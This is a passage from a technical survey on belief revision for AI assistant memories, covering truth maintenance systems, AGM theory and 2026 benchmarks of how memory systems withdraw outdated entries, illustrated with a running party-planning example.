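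*Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that leaves more of the decision to the user. When the user adds an entry to a list, the software retrieves related entries, and a model marks each as a direct conflict, a possible conflict or no conflict, and gives its reason. In one example, a student's assistant records that the student has become enthusiastic about cryptocurrency. The model flags an older entry about admiring Warren Buffett's investment strategies because Buffett has publicly dismissed cryptocurrencies, a conflict that rules written in advance would probably miss.

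In early trials, users considered missed conflicts catastrophic and false alarms easy to dismiss at a glance, so the designers made the detector flag more possible conflicts. It found 1.6 times as large a share of the real conflicts as a model that read the whole list, but that model's warnings were 1.6 times as likely to be correct.

Twelve people then used both the interface and ChatGPT Canvas, an ordinary AI document editor, to add new information to lists of 30 entries. Half of them always checked for conflicts before letting the AI change anything. The participants took longer with the new interface, averaging 5 minutes 41 seconds per task compared with 4 minutes 7 seconds in Canvas, and initiated more edits themselves, 4 per task compared with 0.65. Most felt more in control, and they did not report a significantly higher workload. Vaithilingam and colleagues counted a task as failed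 only if time ran out, so the study doesn't establish whether the finished lists contained fewer contradictions.

The participants also relied on the software more than they admitted. Most said they would not trust an AI's changes without checking them, but in half of the 18 cases where Canvas failed to find any conflict, the participant accepted the result without checking further. With the new interface, five of the twelve skipped parts of the list that it had not flagged, so any conflict the detector missed there would have stayed in the memory.

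## Truth maintenance and belief revision in classical AI

BeliefBank's solver could reject the planner's new capacity of 60 because it would count the old figure and the conclusion drawn from it as separate evidence. By the late 1970s, AI researchers had an answer to this problem in programs called truth maintenance systems, which record the support for each conclusion and withdraw the conclusion when that support is lost. In the 1980s, philosophers and logicians set out rules that any rational change of belief should obey, regardless of the program that carries it out. Some recent memory systems for language models build on these ideas.

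### Doyle's truth maintenance system

Jon Doyle described his truth maintenance system in a master's thesis at MIT in 1978 and published it the following year. In *Truth Maintenance*, McAllester (1990) calls it an independent module that maintained beliefs for general problem-solving programs.

Programs that searched through combinations of choices often repeated their own work. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) gives an example with three two-way choices, each of which leads to a slow calculation. A program that tests all eight combinations separately does 24 of these calculations. One that backs up to its most recent choice after each failure does 14, of which eight are unnecessary. A program that records which results depend on which choices can reuse old results and go straight back to a choice that caused the failure.

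Doyle's system keeps this record as nodes, which usually stand for claims, and justifications, which are single steps of reasoning. Each justification lists the claims that must be believed for the step to work, the claims that must *not* be believed, and the conclusion. A node is "in" if at least one of its justifications currently works, and otherwise "out". A claim can be out without being false. If the planner has no reason to think either that the hall has a stage or that it lacks one, both claims are out.

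A justification with no conditions makes its conclusion a premise. If a justification depends on some claim not being believed, its conclusion is an assumption, which stands until there is a reason to believe that claim. The table shows the planner's record at the first session, the discovery of the new figure, and the repair. The planner has guessed from the hall's size that it has a stage.

| Claim | Must be in | Must be out | First session | New figure found | After repair |
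|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The page listed 80 | (premise) | | in | in | in |
| 70 guests are coming | (premise) | | in | in | in |
| The figure of 80 is wrong | (no justification yet) | | out | out | in |
| The hall holds 80 | The page listed 80 | The figure of 80 is wrong | in | in | out |
| The hall suits the guests | The hall holds 80; 70 guests are coming | | in | in | out |
| The hall has a stage | The hall holds 80 | | in | in | out |
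| The page now lists 60 | (premise) | | | in | in |
| The figure of 60 is wrong | (no justification yet) | | | out | out |
| The hall holds 60 | The page now lists 60 | The figure of 60 is wrong | | in | in |
| Contradiction | The hall holds 80; the hall holds 60 | | | in | out |

The system can't recognize that two capacities for one hall contradict each other, so the planner has to add the contradiction node itself. When that node comes in, the system traces its justification back to the two capacities assumed and picks one as the culprit, say 80. That assumption held only while the record had no reason to believe "The figure of 80 is wrong", so the system justifies that claim on the grounds that the page listed 80 and the hall holds 60. It then relabels everything downstream. The capacity of 80 goes out, followed by the two conclusions that rested on it, and the contradiction disappears.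 The page did list 80 in the first session, so that premise stays in.

The repair is reversible. If the venue explains that 60 was a typing error, the belief "The figure of 60 is wrong" comes in and the capacity of 60 goes out. That removes the reason for rejecting 80, so 80 comes back in, along with the conclusions about the guests and the stage. The planner doesn't have to work them out again.

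Nothing in the record made 80 the right figure to retract. The system could have retracted 60 instead and left the booking in place, because the justifications don't favor newer pages over older ones. A careful designer would have the planner record the new listing as a reason to think the old figure wrong, so that no contradiction arises. The planner had stored both capacities as assumptions. The system never retracts a premise to remove a contradiction, so if both capacities had been premises, both would have remained, along with the contradiction.

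A conclusion can also survive the loss of one justification if it has another. If the manager had separately agreed to open the terrace for the party, that agreement could have justified "The hall suits the guests" and kept it in when 80 went out.

### Why circular support has to be excluded

Suppose the planner draws up a seating plan for 70 because the hall suits 70 guests, and later notes that the hall suits 70 guests because the seating plan has a place for everyone. When the capacity of 80 goes out, these two claims could keep each other in. Every justification would still be satisfied, but nothing outside the pair would support either claim any longer.

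*Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) gives two conditions for an acceptable labelling. The conclusion of every working justification must be in, and every claim that is in must have a noncircular argument behind it. The planner may store a loop of two claims that support each other, which does no harm while the capacity also supports the loop. Without that outside support, both claims are labelled out.

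Conditions that require a claim to be absent create a different difficulty, because they can allow more than one acceptable labelling or none. If the planner records "use the hall unless we use the restaurant" and "use the restaurant unless we use the hall", two labellings are acceptable, and the system tries to choose the one closest to the current labelling. If a claim's only justification is its own absence, no labelling is acceptable, because the claim has to come in when it is out and loses its support once it is in. De Kleer notes that loops of this kind can keep the program running forever and that detecting them takes a lot of computation.

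These conditions also affect how long an update takes. Doyle estimated that when no justification depends on a claim being absent, the time grows at worst with the cube of the number of claims, and usually much more slowly. When some justifications do depend on absent claims, the time can grow exponentially in a typical system.

### De Kleer's assumption-based system

Doyle's system works with one set of beliefs at a time. Once it has settled on 60, the planner can't easily work out what would follow if 80 were right, or compare the two cases. This was a serious problem for de Kleer, who was writing programs to find faults in electronic circuits. Such a program assumes that each component works and gets the most information from comparing predictions that conflict.

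His assumption-based system keeps the conflicting cases side by side. It attaches to each claim a label, which lists the sets of assumptions that are enough to derive it. A set of assumptions that leads to a contradiction is called a nogood. The system maintains four properties in every label:

- Consistent: no set in the label contains a nogood.
- Sound: the claim really follows from each set, given the justifications.
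- Complete: any consistent set of assumptions that yields the claim contains one of the sets in the label.
- Minimal: no set in the label contains another.

For the party, let *A* be the assumption that the first listing of 80 is right, *B* that the later listing of 60 is right, *G* that 70 guests will come, and *T* that the venue will open its terrace, which has room for 20 more. The planner expects a hall for 80 to have a stage, and the band could play either there or on the terrace.

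| Claim | Follows from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The hall holds 80 | *A* | {*A*} |
| The hall holds 60 | *B* | {*B*} |
| There is room for the guests | 80 places and 70 guests, or 60 places, the terrace and 70 guests | {*A*, *G*}, {*B*, *T*, *G*} |
| The band has somewhere to play | 80 places, or the terrace | {*A*}, {*T*} |

The hall can't hold both 80 and 60, so {*A*, *B*} is a nogood. The planner now adds the claim that the party can go ahead with a band, which needs both room for the guests and somewhere for the band. To compute its label, the system takes one set from each of those two labels, in every possible pairing, and merges them:

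| Set for the guests | Set for the band | Merged set | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| {*A*, *G*} | {*A*} | {*A*, *G*} | keep |
| {*A*, *G*} | {*T*} | {*A*, *G*, *T*} | drop, because it contains {*A*, *G*} |
| {*B*, *T*, *G*} | {*A*} | {*A*, *B*, *G*, *T*} | drop, because it contains the nogood {*A*, *B*} |
| {*B*, *T*, *G*} | {*T*} | {*B*, *T*, *G*} | keep |

The label is therefore {*A*, *G*}, {*B*, *T*, *G*}. If the planner trusts the new page and expects 70 guests, its assumptions are {*B*, *G*}. Neither set in the label is contained in {*B*, *G*}, so the party can't go ahead unless the venue opens the terrace. The planner only has to compare sets in this way to switch cases, without retracting or relabelling anything.

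Circular justifications need no special treatment here. If the room for the guests supports the seating plan and the seating plan supports the room, each passes its sets of assumptions to the other, but the loop creates no new sets, so both labels stay empty without outside support.

### How labels grow

In the example above, combining two labels of two sets each gave four combinations, and pruning left two. But pruning removes nothing if a party needs several things and each can come about in two independent ways, because every combination is then a different minimal set. The planner records only two justifications for each need and one for the final conclusion, but the conclusion's label doubles in size with each added need. Ten needs give 1,024 sets, and 20 give more than a million.

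De Kleer thought such cases would be rare and called the system practical with 1,000 assumptions, even though these have 2<sup>1000</sup> possible combinations. Most combinations are usually inconsistent, and a small nogood such as {*A*, *B*} rules out every larger set that contains it. He argued that to force the system through all the combinations, someone would have to do exponential work to set up the problem or choose a problem with exponentially many solutions. The party is the second kind of problem, because each combination is a workable way to hold it. Labels tended to grow combinatorially as problems became more complex, however, and later versions of the system compressed them.

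A planner that needs only one workable arrangement gains little from a list of a million. De Kleer says his truth maintenance system suits tasks that require all solutions, while older systems are better suited to finding one.

Withdrawing a justification can also take a lot of computation. If the justification helped to establish a nogood, the system may have to restore other nogoods and recheck every label. De Kleer recommends adding an extra assumption to each justification that may later fail, then declaring that assumption contradictory to withdraw the justification. This takes little computation, but it rules out the assumption permanently. If the venue later restored the capacity of 80, the planner would need a new assumption to support it.

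### A theory of rational change

Doyle and de Kleer wrote programs, whereas Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, studied what it means to add a proposition to a theory or remove one. The resulting framework is known as AGM, after their initials.

AGM represents what someone believes as a belief set, *K*, which contains every logical consequence of its members. No person or program can list all these consequences. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted *K* as what someone is *committed* to believing, which may be much more than they actually believe. This is close to Hamblin's commitment store, except that Hamblin's speakers become committed through what they say.

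The theory has three operations:

- Expansion, *K* + *p*, adds *p* and everything that then follows, and removes nothing.
- Contraction, *K* ÷ *p*, removes *p* and enough other claims that *p* no longer follows.
- Revision, *K* \* *p*, adds *p* and removes whatever it must to keep the result consistent.

Only expansion has a single possible outcome. Suppose the planner believes that the hall and the caterer are both free on Saturday, then learns that they may not both be. It has to stop believing the combination, but logic doesn't determine which half to give up. AGM contraction starts from the largest parts of *K* that don't imply the combination. One of them keeps the claim about the hall, and another keeps the claim about the caterer. A selection function picks the best of these parts, and the result is what the selected parts have in common. If the planner trusts the hall's calendar more,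 it selects the first part and keeps the claim about the hall. If it selects both, it keeps only the claim that at least one of the two is free.

One way to choose which claims to give up is to rank them by entrenchment, which is how reluctant someone should be to lose them. Gärdenfors proposed, for example, that laws of nature should generally outrank single facts because laws explain more.

Revision combines the other two operations, in what logicians call the Levi identity:

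> *K* \* *p* = (*K* ÷ not-*p*) + *p*

To accept that the hall holds 60, the planner first gives up the claim that it doesn't. That claim follows from the capacity of 80 and the rule that a hall has one capacity. The rule is presumably more entrenched, so the planner gives up the capacity of 80. The claim also follows from "the hall suits the guests", the guest count and the rule that 70 people don't fit in a space for 60. If the planner is surer of the guest count and that rule, it gives up its belief that the hall suits the guests. Then it adds the claim that the hall holds 60, along with everything that now follows.

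The order matters for belief sets. Adding 60 first would produce a contradiction, and in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. The planner would then believe every sentence and could not recover its earlier beliefs.

Six basic postulates describe what any revision should do:

| Postulate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Closure | The result contains all its own logical consequences. |
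| Success | The result contains the new claim. |
| Inclusion | The result contains nothing that simply adding the new claim would not give. |
| Vacuity | If the new claim is compatible with the old beliefs, nothing is lost. |
| Consistency | The result is consistent unless the new claim contradicts itself. |
| Extensionality | Logically equivalent claims produce the same result. |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Success the most controversial of these. A planner that followed it would accept a capacity of 60 as readily from a guest's vague recollection as from the venue's page. Variants called semi-revision first weigh the new claim against the beliefs it contradicts and may reject it. A ledger that receives remarks from many sources probably needs a step like this.

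AGM also leaves time out. The planner may read 60 because the old page was wrong, or because the venue has since reduced the limit. Logicians call the first case "revision" and the second "update", and the two can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the planner knows that either the hall or the restaurant is free on Saturday, but not both. If it learns that the hall was the free one, it should conclude that the restaurant is taken. If it learns instead that a cancellation has since freed the hall, it should conclude that the hall had been booked and the restaurant was free, so both may now be free. One remedy is to attach a time to each claim, so that the planner can keep both "the hall held 80 in March" and "the hall holds 60 in May".

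### Giving up a claim and taking it back

Contraction has postulates of its own, and one of them, recovery, has caused more debate than any other in the field. It requires that removing *p* and then adding it back restores every original belief:

> *K* is contained in (*K* ÷ *p*) + *p*

The purpose is to prevent unnecessary loss of beliefs. Someone who stops believing that there is a dollar in their pocket, and then finds it there, seems to return to their original beliefs.

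The recovery rule gives strange results when the claim that returns is vaguer than the claims that were lost. Suppose the planner finds that the page listing 80 describes a different hall. It gives up even the belief that its own hall holds at least 50 people, so it must also give up the figure of 80. A friend who has been there then says that the hall holds at least 50. Under recovery, the planner must again believe that it holds 80, though its only source for that was the wrong page. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar case. Someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, discovers that the book is a novel, and later learns from a reliable source that she had a child. Recovery would bring back the belief that she had both a son and a daughter.

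Belief sets in AGM are logically closed, so one that contains "the hall holds 80" also contains "if the hall holds at least 50, it holds 80", because a conditional follows from its second half alone. Giving up "at least 50" doesn't require giving up this conditional, and AGM's contraction always keeps it. If "at least 50" is later added back, it and the conditional together imply "the hall holds 80" again.

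Logicians have tried to replace recovery while keeping closure. One substitute, which allows a claim to be removed only if it helped imply the claim being given up, entails recovery for belief sets. Another operation avoids recovery but ties unrelated beliefs together. Given any two beliefs that are not logical truths, removing at least one of them also removes the other. A scholar might be unable to stop believing that her car is outside without also giving up her belief that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*.

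A belief base, which is a finite list of the claims that someone holds in their own right, avoids this problem. The conditional about 50 and 80 isn't on the planner's list, so it can't restore anything. A ledger is also a finite list, so the theory of belief bases is the more useful guide for its designers.

Two belief bases can imply the same beliefs and still respond differently to change. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a proposal and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal politician, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately. Bob infers the second from the first, because he believes Smith will vote for the proposal if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party opposes it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. A ledger that stored only the two shared conclusions would not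 record this difference.

### Keeping reasons or keeping beliefs

The two traditions treat the planner's guess about the stage differently. Doyle's system drops the guess along with the capacity of 80, which was the only reason for believing it. On a coherence view, which AGM is usually taken to express, the planner may keep any belief that fits with the rest, whatever its origin, and should give up as few as possible. The planner can therefore keep the guess, since a hall for 60 can also have a stage.

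In *The dynamics of belief systems*, Gärdenfors defends the coherence view, as did the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Doyle answers their objections in defending his own system. One objection, from psychology, is that people rarely remember why they came to believe something and often go on believing it after the evidence for it has been discredited. Doyle accepts this but replies that a program can be useful without reasoning as people do.

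Harman also held that people may keep a belief until they have a specific reason to drop it. Doyle answers that his system can represent this policy. The planner could give "the hall has a stage" an extra justification that holds as long as nobody has challenged the claim. It would then keep that belief even after losing the 80. But a planner that did this for every claim would never withdraw a conclusion merely because it had lost its grounds, so designers have to decide which claims to protect this way.

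Gärdenfors called it "intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs", and thought the effort wasted because justifications seldom fail. Doyle points out that AGM also demands a lot of computation. Even if the entrenchment ranking never changes, revision time can grow exponentially with the size of the belief base. If the ranking does change, and carries the same information as a set of reasons, keeping it current should take about as much work as keeping the reasons. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) reports that AGM revision is generally co-NP-complete. No known method is therefore fast in every case, so large systems have to approximate it.

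Gärdenfors also argued that a separate record of reasons is unnecessary because the entrenchment ranking already contains that information. Suppose someone believes that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat. If the rain is Oscar's only reason for wearing it, a suitable ranking ensures that giving up the first belief means giving up the second. If he wears it in all weathers, a different ranking preserves the second belief. But Gärdenfors conceded that, under one definition of a reason in terms of the ranking, three beliefs could each be a reason for the next in a circle. Doyle built his system to exclude such circular support.

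The foundations and coherence approaches to belief revision are closer than their names suggest. *Providing foundations for coherentism* (1999) argues that the usual reading of AGM as a coherence theory is untenable because it ignores the difference between derived and non-derived beliefs. For example, someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France also believes that either Paris or Rome is, but hardly anyone would count the second belief as support for the first.

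There is a strong case for recording reasons in an assistant's ledger. They take little storage, web pages and guest lists change often, and a user who relied on the stage would want to know that it was only a guess from the hall's size. But the coherence view is a useful warning about incomplete records. If the planner had also seen a photograph of the stage but never recorded it, Doyle's system would withdraw a true claim because the better reason for it was missing.

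### The reasoner outside the record

In both systems, a separate program does the reasoning. De Kleer illustrates this with a problem solver that starts from the statements that *a* has property *P* and that everything with property *P* has property *Q*, and infers that *a* has property *Q*. The truth maintenance system receives these three statements as plain symbols, with a note that the third follows from the first two, and would store an invalid step the same way.

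The reasoner must therefore recognise that "the hall holds 80" and "the maximum occupancy is 80" are the same claim and attach both to one node. De Kleer calls this crucial, because otherwise a change to one wording won't reach conclusions that rest on the other. The reasoner must also list the right grounds for each conclusion. If the planner recorded only the guest count as its reason for thinking the hall suitable, that conclusion would stay in when the capacity of 80 went out. If it also listed the date, moving the party by a day would withdraw a conclusion that was still sound.

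The problem solvers of the 1980s were better able to record their justifications than language models are, because they applied explicit rules and could report each rule as they used it. A language model has to describe its reasons in words, and the description may not match what produced the answer. Almeida and Casals argue that the theory of belief bases is now mature enough for use in real agents, but a better theory of revision would not correct a justification that was wrong when the model wrote it.

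Doyle's system only keeps beliefs in line with their recorded reasons and depends on the reasoner to identify contradictions, so he objected to the common description of it as keeping beliefs consistent. Doyle (1983) had already called "reason maintenance" a less deceptive name than "truth maintenance". If the hall's limit was 60 all along and nobody tells the system, "The hall holds 80" stays in, with a valid justification.

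## Withdrawing entries when their grounds fail

Doyle's system could withdraw the planner's guess about the stage because a separate program had listed exactly what the guess depended on. In an assistant's ledger, a language model has to supply those grounds, detect when one fails and determine which entries still hold. In tests published in 2026, models often dropped a sound conclusion when someone openly withdrew one reason for it, and often kept an outdated conclusion when nobody mentioned that anything had changed.

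### Conclusions that should survive

In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) asked ten open-weight models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. In one example, B has both priority and the highest score, so the model answers B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. The answer should still be B, because B has the highest score. In other cases a rival has the highest score, so the answer should change.

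The researchers also adapted three existing tests of reasoning. The table shows average accuracy when the models answered without writing out any reasoning.

| Task | Before the withdrawal | After, if the answer should stay | After, if it should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 46.7% | 93.1% |
| Tracking events (bAbI) | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% |
| Logic (FOLIO) | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% |
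| Logic (ProofWriter) | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% |

The 93.1% is weaker evidence of good revision than it looks, because a model that always abandons B will do well whenever B is wrong. Qwen3 14B got every changed answer right but kept a correct answer only 17.1% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B scored 96.8% on the first measure and 91.1% on the second, so even a small model can do well on both.

Writing a short explanation before the answer raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. Telling models to review the remaining evidence added only 3.2 points on average across the four tasks. Fine-tuning on the candidate task brought all five models tried to almost 99% or higher on that task. It improved the kept answers on the other tasks by only 2 to 6 points on average, so the models had probably learned something specific to the candidate task. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, and frontier models may do much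 better.

A ledger can avoid some of these mistakes if it records all the grounds for each conclusion. Ordinary code can then check whether another recorded ground supports the conclusion, so the model doesn't have to work this out from the conversation.

### Changes that nobody announces

Users rarely say which of their earlier statements no longer hold. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 scenarios in which they have to infer such changes. In one, a user says they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The researchers placed the two remarks in histories of up to 150,000 tokens and asked three questions about each scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 55.2% overall, while GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%.

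| Question to Gemini 3.1 Pro | The same fact has changed | A related fact has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Can you suggest a commute plan? | 71% | 55% |
| Since the user cycles daily, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | 30% | 14% |

The example questions all come from the cycling scenario, which belongs in the last column. An example for the middle column is a user who lives in Seattle and later sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland.

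Gemini usually recognised the change when asked about it, but mostly went along with questions that assumed the old situation. However, every scenario contains a change, so the benchmark can't measure how often a system rejects memories that still hold. Some of the expected inferences are also doubtful, such as taking a scorpion in a user's boot as proof that they no longer live in Portland.

Retrieving the new information often wasn't enough. With LightMem, one of the memory systems tested, the new evidence appeared in the search results for 77.5% of the direct questions, but the assistant failed 56.1% of those. LightMem could also have dealt with the conflict when the new remark arrived. It found the old entry in 60.5% of cases, but classified only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update.

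Chao and colleagues therefore built CUPMem, which makes the decision when new information arrives. A model finds the entries that might be affected and labels each one keep, stale, replace or unknown. The search also covers related subjects, so when a user moves to another city, CUPMem checks entries about their commute. With GPT-4o mini, the score rose from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from questions that asked about the old situation or assumed it. On requests such as the commute plan, CUPMem reached only 32% and 43%, well below Gemini without CUPMem.

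The best score in *STALE* is no longer a good guide to what is possible. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the scenarios with related changes to an agent that rejoins a project after an absence. Its system looks for events that might undermine an entry, then uses another model call to check each suspected pair. Gemini 3 Flash scored 88.8% with this system and 70.3% with the best of five other methods, though the altered set-up means these scores can't be compared directly with the table above. In another test, the system kept 92.6% to 98.3% of the valid information and rejected at least 98.4% of the invalid information. It brought no consistent benefit where updates explicitly replaced old values, so a ledger can reserve the extra model calls for changes that have to be inferred.

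### How PACMI spreads a withdrawal

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe a memory system that works much like a truth maintenance system for entries in ordinary language. It stores links that show which entries support others and which decisions used them. If the planner learned that the hall holds 60, PACMI would proceed as follows:

1. The software adds the new figure and ranks the stored entries by similarity of meaning, shared words and matching subject. It keeps up to six candidates.
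2. A language model labels how the new figure relates to each candidate: duplicate, refinement, update, contradiction, compatible at another time, or unrelated. Fixed rules then correct labels that don't suit the type of fact or its dates.
3. Only an update or contradiction can displace an entry. Here "the hall holds 80" becomes *superseded*.
4. The software follows the links from that entry. "The hall suits 70 guests" becomes *needs verification*, and the decision to book, which used that conclusion, becomes *historical only*. All other entries stay *active*.
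5. When the user asks about the present, the software favours active entries and gives the model the five best matches. A separate model call checks whether the question assumes a superseded fact. If it does, the software adds the old and new facts to the prompt.

The links keep the withdrawal from spreading too far. An entry that says the restaurant holds 80 closely resembles the old claim about the hall, but it stays active because no link connects them. PACMI also never starts a withdrawal at an entry that depends on another one, so the model doesn't have to judge indirect effects. As a result, PACMI can't act on a remark that contradicts only a dependent entry. For example, the manager might say that the hall is unsuitable for 70 guests because of its fire exits, which would contradict the conclusion but not the claim about capacity.

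PACMI also doesn't check whether any remaining grounds still support a conclusion. If the terrace provided enough room by itself, Doyle's system would keep the conclusion, but PACMI would still mark it for verification. Marking the conclusion does little harm, but the booking would become historical even though the reason for it might still be good.

The test had 100 cases, each with six entries, one new piece of evidence and three questions.

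| Method | Question about the present | Question that assumes the old fact | Question about the past | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by meaning | 95% | 28% | 100% | 74% |
| Model rewrites entries in place | 100% | 47% | 42% | 63% |
| Linked notes, in the style of A-Mem | 100% | 71% | 100% | 90% |
| PACMI | 100% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

Most of PACMI's advantage came from the check in the last step. When Wang and colleagues removed it, errors on the 100 questions that assumed an old fact rose from 3 to 50. When they instead stopped withdrawals from spreading, errors across all 300 questions rose only from 3 to 11, which could be chance (p = 0.057). The ledger had six entries and the prompt had room for five, so the new evidence was usually in the prompt anyway. Spreading might therefore matter more in a large ledger.

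The benchmark supplied the links between entries, and every case had the same chain of three entries. No case contained a dependent entry that should have survived, so the absence of wrongful withdrawals in the results is very weak evidence that such errors are rare.

### Recording grounds with the conclusion

Largely the same group tested whether a model can write the links itself. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that checks software libraries and other objects before publishing them. Suppose a library that uses a digitally signed component passes its check, and the agent stores the verdict. Many sessions later, a user mentions that the issuer has revoked the signing key. The notice doesn't name the library, so a search for the library finds only the old verdict.

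In the Tether system, the model records each verdict with a list of the exact versions it rests on. Whenever the agent later retrieves the verdict, ordinary code follows these links through the whole store. If anything along the chain has failed, or if the store mentions a newer version of it, the agent sees the verdict as unsettled and can repeat the check.

The table shows results with GPT-6 Luna over 720 requests. The middle column covers only objects that should have failed because of something they depended on.

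| Memory | Faulty objects published | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts without links | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| All old verdicts unsettled after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Tether withdrew 9.6% of the verdicts that were still sound, always because a newer version of something existed. These mistakes do little harm, because the stored verdict survives and the agent only has to run another check. Tether also withdraws a verdict if any one of its grounds fails. That rule suits software, where one bad component makes the whole faulty, but a conclusion with two independent reasons needs a different one.

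Missing links did much more damage. In the main test, users stated what an object depended on in the same message that asked for the check, and the model recorded 99.8% of the links. When users gave this information in an earlier session, the model recorded 84.0% of the links, and the agent published 9.4% of the faulty objects. When users gave it two sessions after the verdict, the model recorded 65.8% and the agent published 22.1%. The agent published 1 of 370 faulty objects when the chain was complete and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. A weaker model, Qwen3.5 35B, published 30.1% even in the main test because it failed to record some links and some failures.

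The planner should therefore record "the hall suits 70 guests" together with its grounds. Logging everything the model read is an imperfect substitute. *MemShift* (2026), which studies memories derived from personal data, found that such a log only approximates what an entry depends on.

### Rebuilding what depended on an entry

A dependent entry may need no change. If the planner had derived "the hall holds at least 50" from the figure of 80, the claim would still be true at 60. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) separates entries that merely descend from a changed one from those that are now wrong. Links written by a language model left out 44% to 45% of the descendants but still led to the repair of 97% to 100% of the wrong memories. Missing links can be harmless if the entries they would have led to are still correct, unlike the links missing in Tether's test.

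*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) takes the more cautious approach of withdrawing all the descendants first. It then rebuilds entries from the remaining support and restores only those that pass a check. With complete dependency records, this reduced the share of invalidated memories still visible from 69.8–94.3% to zero. It also recovered more than 91% of the valid replacements that a full rebuild would have produced, at 57–76% of the cost.

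A repair can add errors when it makes an entry agree with a wrong ground. Suppose a ledger has a wrong entry that the hall holds 80 and a correct entry that the party needs a second room. If a model resolves the mismatch by changing the second entry to "no second room needed", the two entries agree but both are wrong.

In *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared four rules for accepting such changes. They applied each rule to the same 130 updates proposed by DeepSeek Flash, then ran new trials in which the model continued from whatever the rule had accepted.

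| Rule | Updates that added errors | Entries wrong after the new trials |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every change | 13 | 4.8% |
| Accept an update only if every change in it passes | 0 | 19.0% |
| Check each change against the accepted values it directly rests on | 5 | 2.4% |
| Require the change and everything it rests on to pass | 0 | 2.4% |

The all-or-nothing rule protected correct entries but rejected good changes that arrived with a bad one. The last rule improved the record in 67 of the 130 updates, compared with 48 for all-or-nothing. It would block the change to the second room because that change relies on the figure of 80, which fails a check against the venue's page.

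Strict checking can leave more entries wrong when the model seldom makes mistakes. Another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, proposed 114 updates, and none added errors under any rule. The last rule still blocked some correct changes because it could not confirm their grounds, and the average share of wrong entries rose from 1.3% to 1.8%. The new trials with DeepSeek included only 12 runs, so the difference between 4.8% and 2.4% may be due to chance. A program could also check the projects' exact rules, while many of an assistant's entries would need a model's judgement.

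### Superseding instead of deleting

Once the planner accepts 60, the software could delete the old figure or keep it, marked as superseded. PACMI's results strongly support keeping it. The method that rewrote entries in place answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, and a version of PACMI that did not preserve historical entries answered 36%. The planner also needs the old figure to explain why it changed its advice, and to restore the earlier conclusions if 60 turns out to be a typing error.

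*Hybrid AI Patterns*, a catalogue by Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), sets out a memory of this kind in executable rules. A model proposes statements, each with a quotation from its source message. The rules accept a statement only if the quotation is genuine and the source has the authority to establish that type of fact. For example, a chat can establish a preferred language but not a university grade. A newer accepted statement supersedes an older one without deleting it, and the rules recompute which statements are current.

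Forgetting a message at someone's request withdraws everything based on it, which can make an older statement current again. In the demonstration, someone asks for messages in German, then later sends a message that says English is fine and also mentions a grade. If the assistant forgets the later message, German becomes the preferred language again. That may be wrong, since the person may have wanted only to remove the grade. A request to forget a statement doesn't mean the statement was false, so the assistant should check before reviving an old preference. Handschuh and colleagues report only a demonstration run of this design and no measurements.

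The software should also keep an entry's original text separate from its current status. Tether recomputes which verdicts are unsettled each time the memory is read. When the researchers stored that result in the memory instead, the share of faulty objects published rose from 0.3% to 2.0%. The model that wrote later entries was reading values that no session had stated, and it left more failed objects marked as passing.

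Keeping old entries is risky if they go back into the context unmarked. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave models four numbered statements and told them that later ones replaced earlier ones. Replacing an unrelated statement with an outdated answer to the question cut Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 100% to 44.6%, and Qwen3 14B's from 100% to 87.8%. The drop may partly reflect the models' general knowledge, because the new facts were invented and the outdated ones were often true. For example, one statement replaced Beaumarchais with Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*.

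Poikarayil and colleagues recommend marking superseded facts as inactive, though they did not test this. For a question about the present, leaving the old figure out of the context is probably safer unless the user's question assumes it.

### When the user still relies on the old claim

Superseding an entry updates the ledger but doesn't change what the user believes. By the time the assistant switches to 60, the user may already have invited 70 people on its earlier advice. A silent correction is harmless if the user never saw the old claim or anything based on it.

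If the user asks where to put tables for 70 in the hall, a check like PACMI's can catch the outdated assumption. Without one, even Gemini 3.1 Pro usually accepted such assumptions in *STALE*. But the check runs only when the user asks a question. To reach a user who doesn't ask, the ledger would need to record which claims the assistant has told them, so that withdrawing one triggers a message.

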